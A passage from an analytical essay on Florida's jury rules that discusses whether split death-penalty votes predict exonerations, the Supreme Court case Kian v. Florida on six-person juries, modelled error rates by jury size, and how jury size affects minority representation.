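The ACLU of Florida's *Jackson v. Florida* states that Florida has had more death row exonerations than any other state. That number alone can't show that split votes are to blame, because it also depends on how many people the state sentences to death and how thoroughly lawyers reexamine their cases.

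To find out whether death sentences that follow split votes are more often mistaken than those that follow unanimous votes, a researcher would have to compare the share of mistaken sentences in each group. Knowing the jury vote in every exoneration would not be enough. If three quarters of a state's death sentences followed split votes, as in Florida since 2023, three quarters of the exonerations would too, even if both kinds of sentence were equally likely to be mistaken.

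Even if exonerations were more common after split votes, that would not show that an eight-vote rule makes a jury more likely to convict an innocent person. Weak evidence of guilt can make jurors reluctant to vote for death, so it may cause both the split and the later exoneration. The finding would still support treating a dissent as a warning, and would be a good reason not to execute anyone when a juror has dissented.

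The voting rule can also change which mistakes come to light, because lawyers and courts pay less attention to prisoners who no longer face execution. If Florida restored unanimity and more innocent people received life sentences instead of death sentences, exonerations might fall even though no fewer innocent people were in prison. Exonerations often take decades, so we can't yet learn much from them about the effects of the 2023 law.

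### Six jurors or twelve

Florida tries capital cases before twelve jurors and all other criminal cases before six (Root 2026, *The Founders Revered the Right to Trial by Jury*). A jury of six convicted Hamed Kian, a chiropractor, of practicing with a suspended license, and a judge sent him to prison. In *Kian v. Florida*, he asks the US Supreme Court to overrule *Williams v. Florida*, the 1970 decision that allowed six-person juries. The court has since held that five jurors are too few, in 1978, and that a jury of six must be unanimous, in 1979.

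The court agreed to hear the case on June 15, 2026. Six states use these smaller juries, according to Sherman's *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors* (2026). Law360's *Justices Let DOJ Argue In Case Over Criminal Jury Size* reports that the case was still undecided on November 9, when the court allowed the federal government to take part in the oral argument.

A victory for Kian would not change the size of Florida's capital juries, but the reasoning could matter for Jackson and Hunt. *Williams* treated the number twelve as a historical accident. In a brief supporting Kian, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2026) argues that the jury right should mean what it meant when the Sixth Amendment was ratified, including a right to at least twelve jurors. *Ramos* relied on similar history to require unanimity. If the court applies this method to jury size,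 Jackson's historical argument will look stronger, though the justices could still treat sentences differently from verdicts.

Twelve jurors protect the innocent better than six in some models of jury voting but not in others. The table uses p = 0.8, a threshold of 0.9 and a unanimity rule under which a split vote results in acquittal.

| How jurors behave | False convictions, six jurors | False convictions, twelve jurors | False acquittals, six jurors | False acquittals, twelve jurors |
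|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote their own signals | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 244 million | 74% | 93% |
| Vote strategically without talking | 0.53% | 0.69% | 61% | 65% |
| Share all their signals, then vote | 1.7% | 0.39% | 9.9% | 1.9% |

A jury of six is slightly less likely than a jury of twelve to convict an innocent defendant, but only if jurors vote strategically without talking. If they share their evidence, a jury of twelve convicts the innocent and acquits the guilty far less often, because it has twice as many signals to pool. Real juries deliberate, so the last row is probably the best guide to which size makes fewer errors, although jurors who hear the same testimony have less independent evidence than the model assumes.

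Larger juries are also more accurate if courts retry every case that ends in a hung jury and jurors follow their signals. With p = 0.8, six-person juries eventually give about 1 in 4,100 defendants the wrong verdict, compared with 1 in 17 million for juries of twelve. But six-person juries need an average of 3.8 trials to reach a verdict, while juries of twelve need 14.6, so a court that wants fewer mistrials has some reason to prefer smaller juries. Before *Ramos*, it could have kept twelve jurors and convicted on fewer guilty votes, but a conviction now requires unanimity.

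Smaller juries are also less likely to include anyone from a minority group. If a group makes up 10% of potential jurors, random selection puts at least one member on 72% of juries of twelve but only 47% of juries of six. The *Hamed Kian Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) cites *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, a 2012 study in which Anwar and colleagues examined felony trials in two Florida counties. They found that juries drawn from all-white pools of potential jurors convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool included at least one Black person. The study compared pools, not juries of different sizes, so it doesn't show how much the gap would shrink if Florida used twelve jurors.
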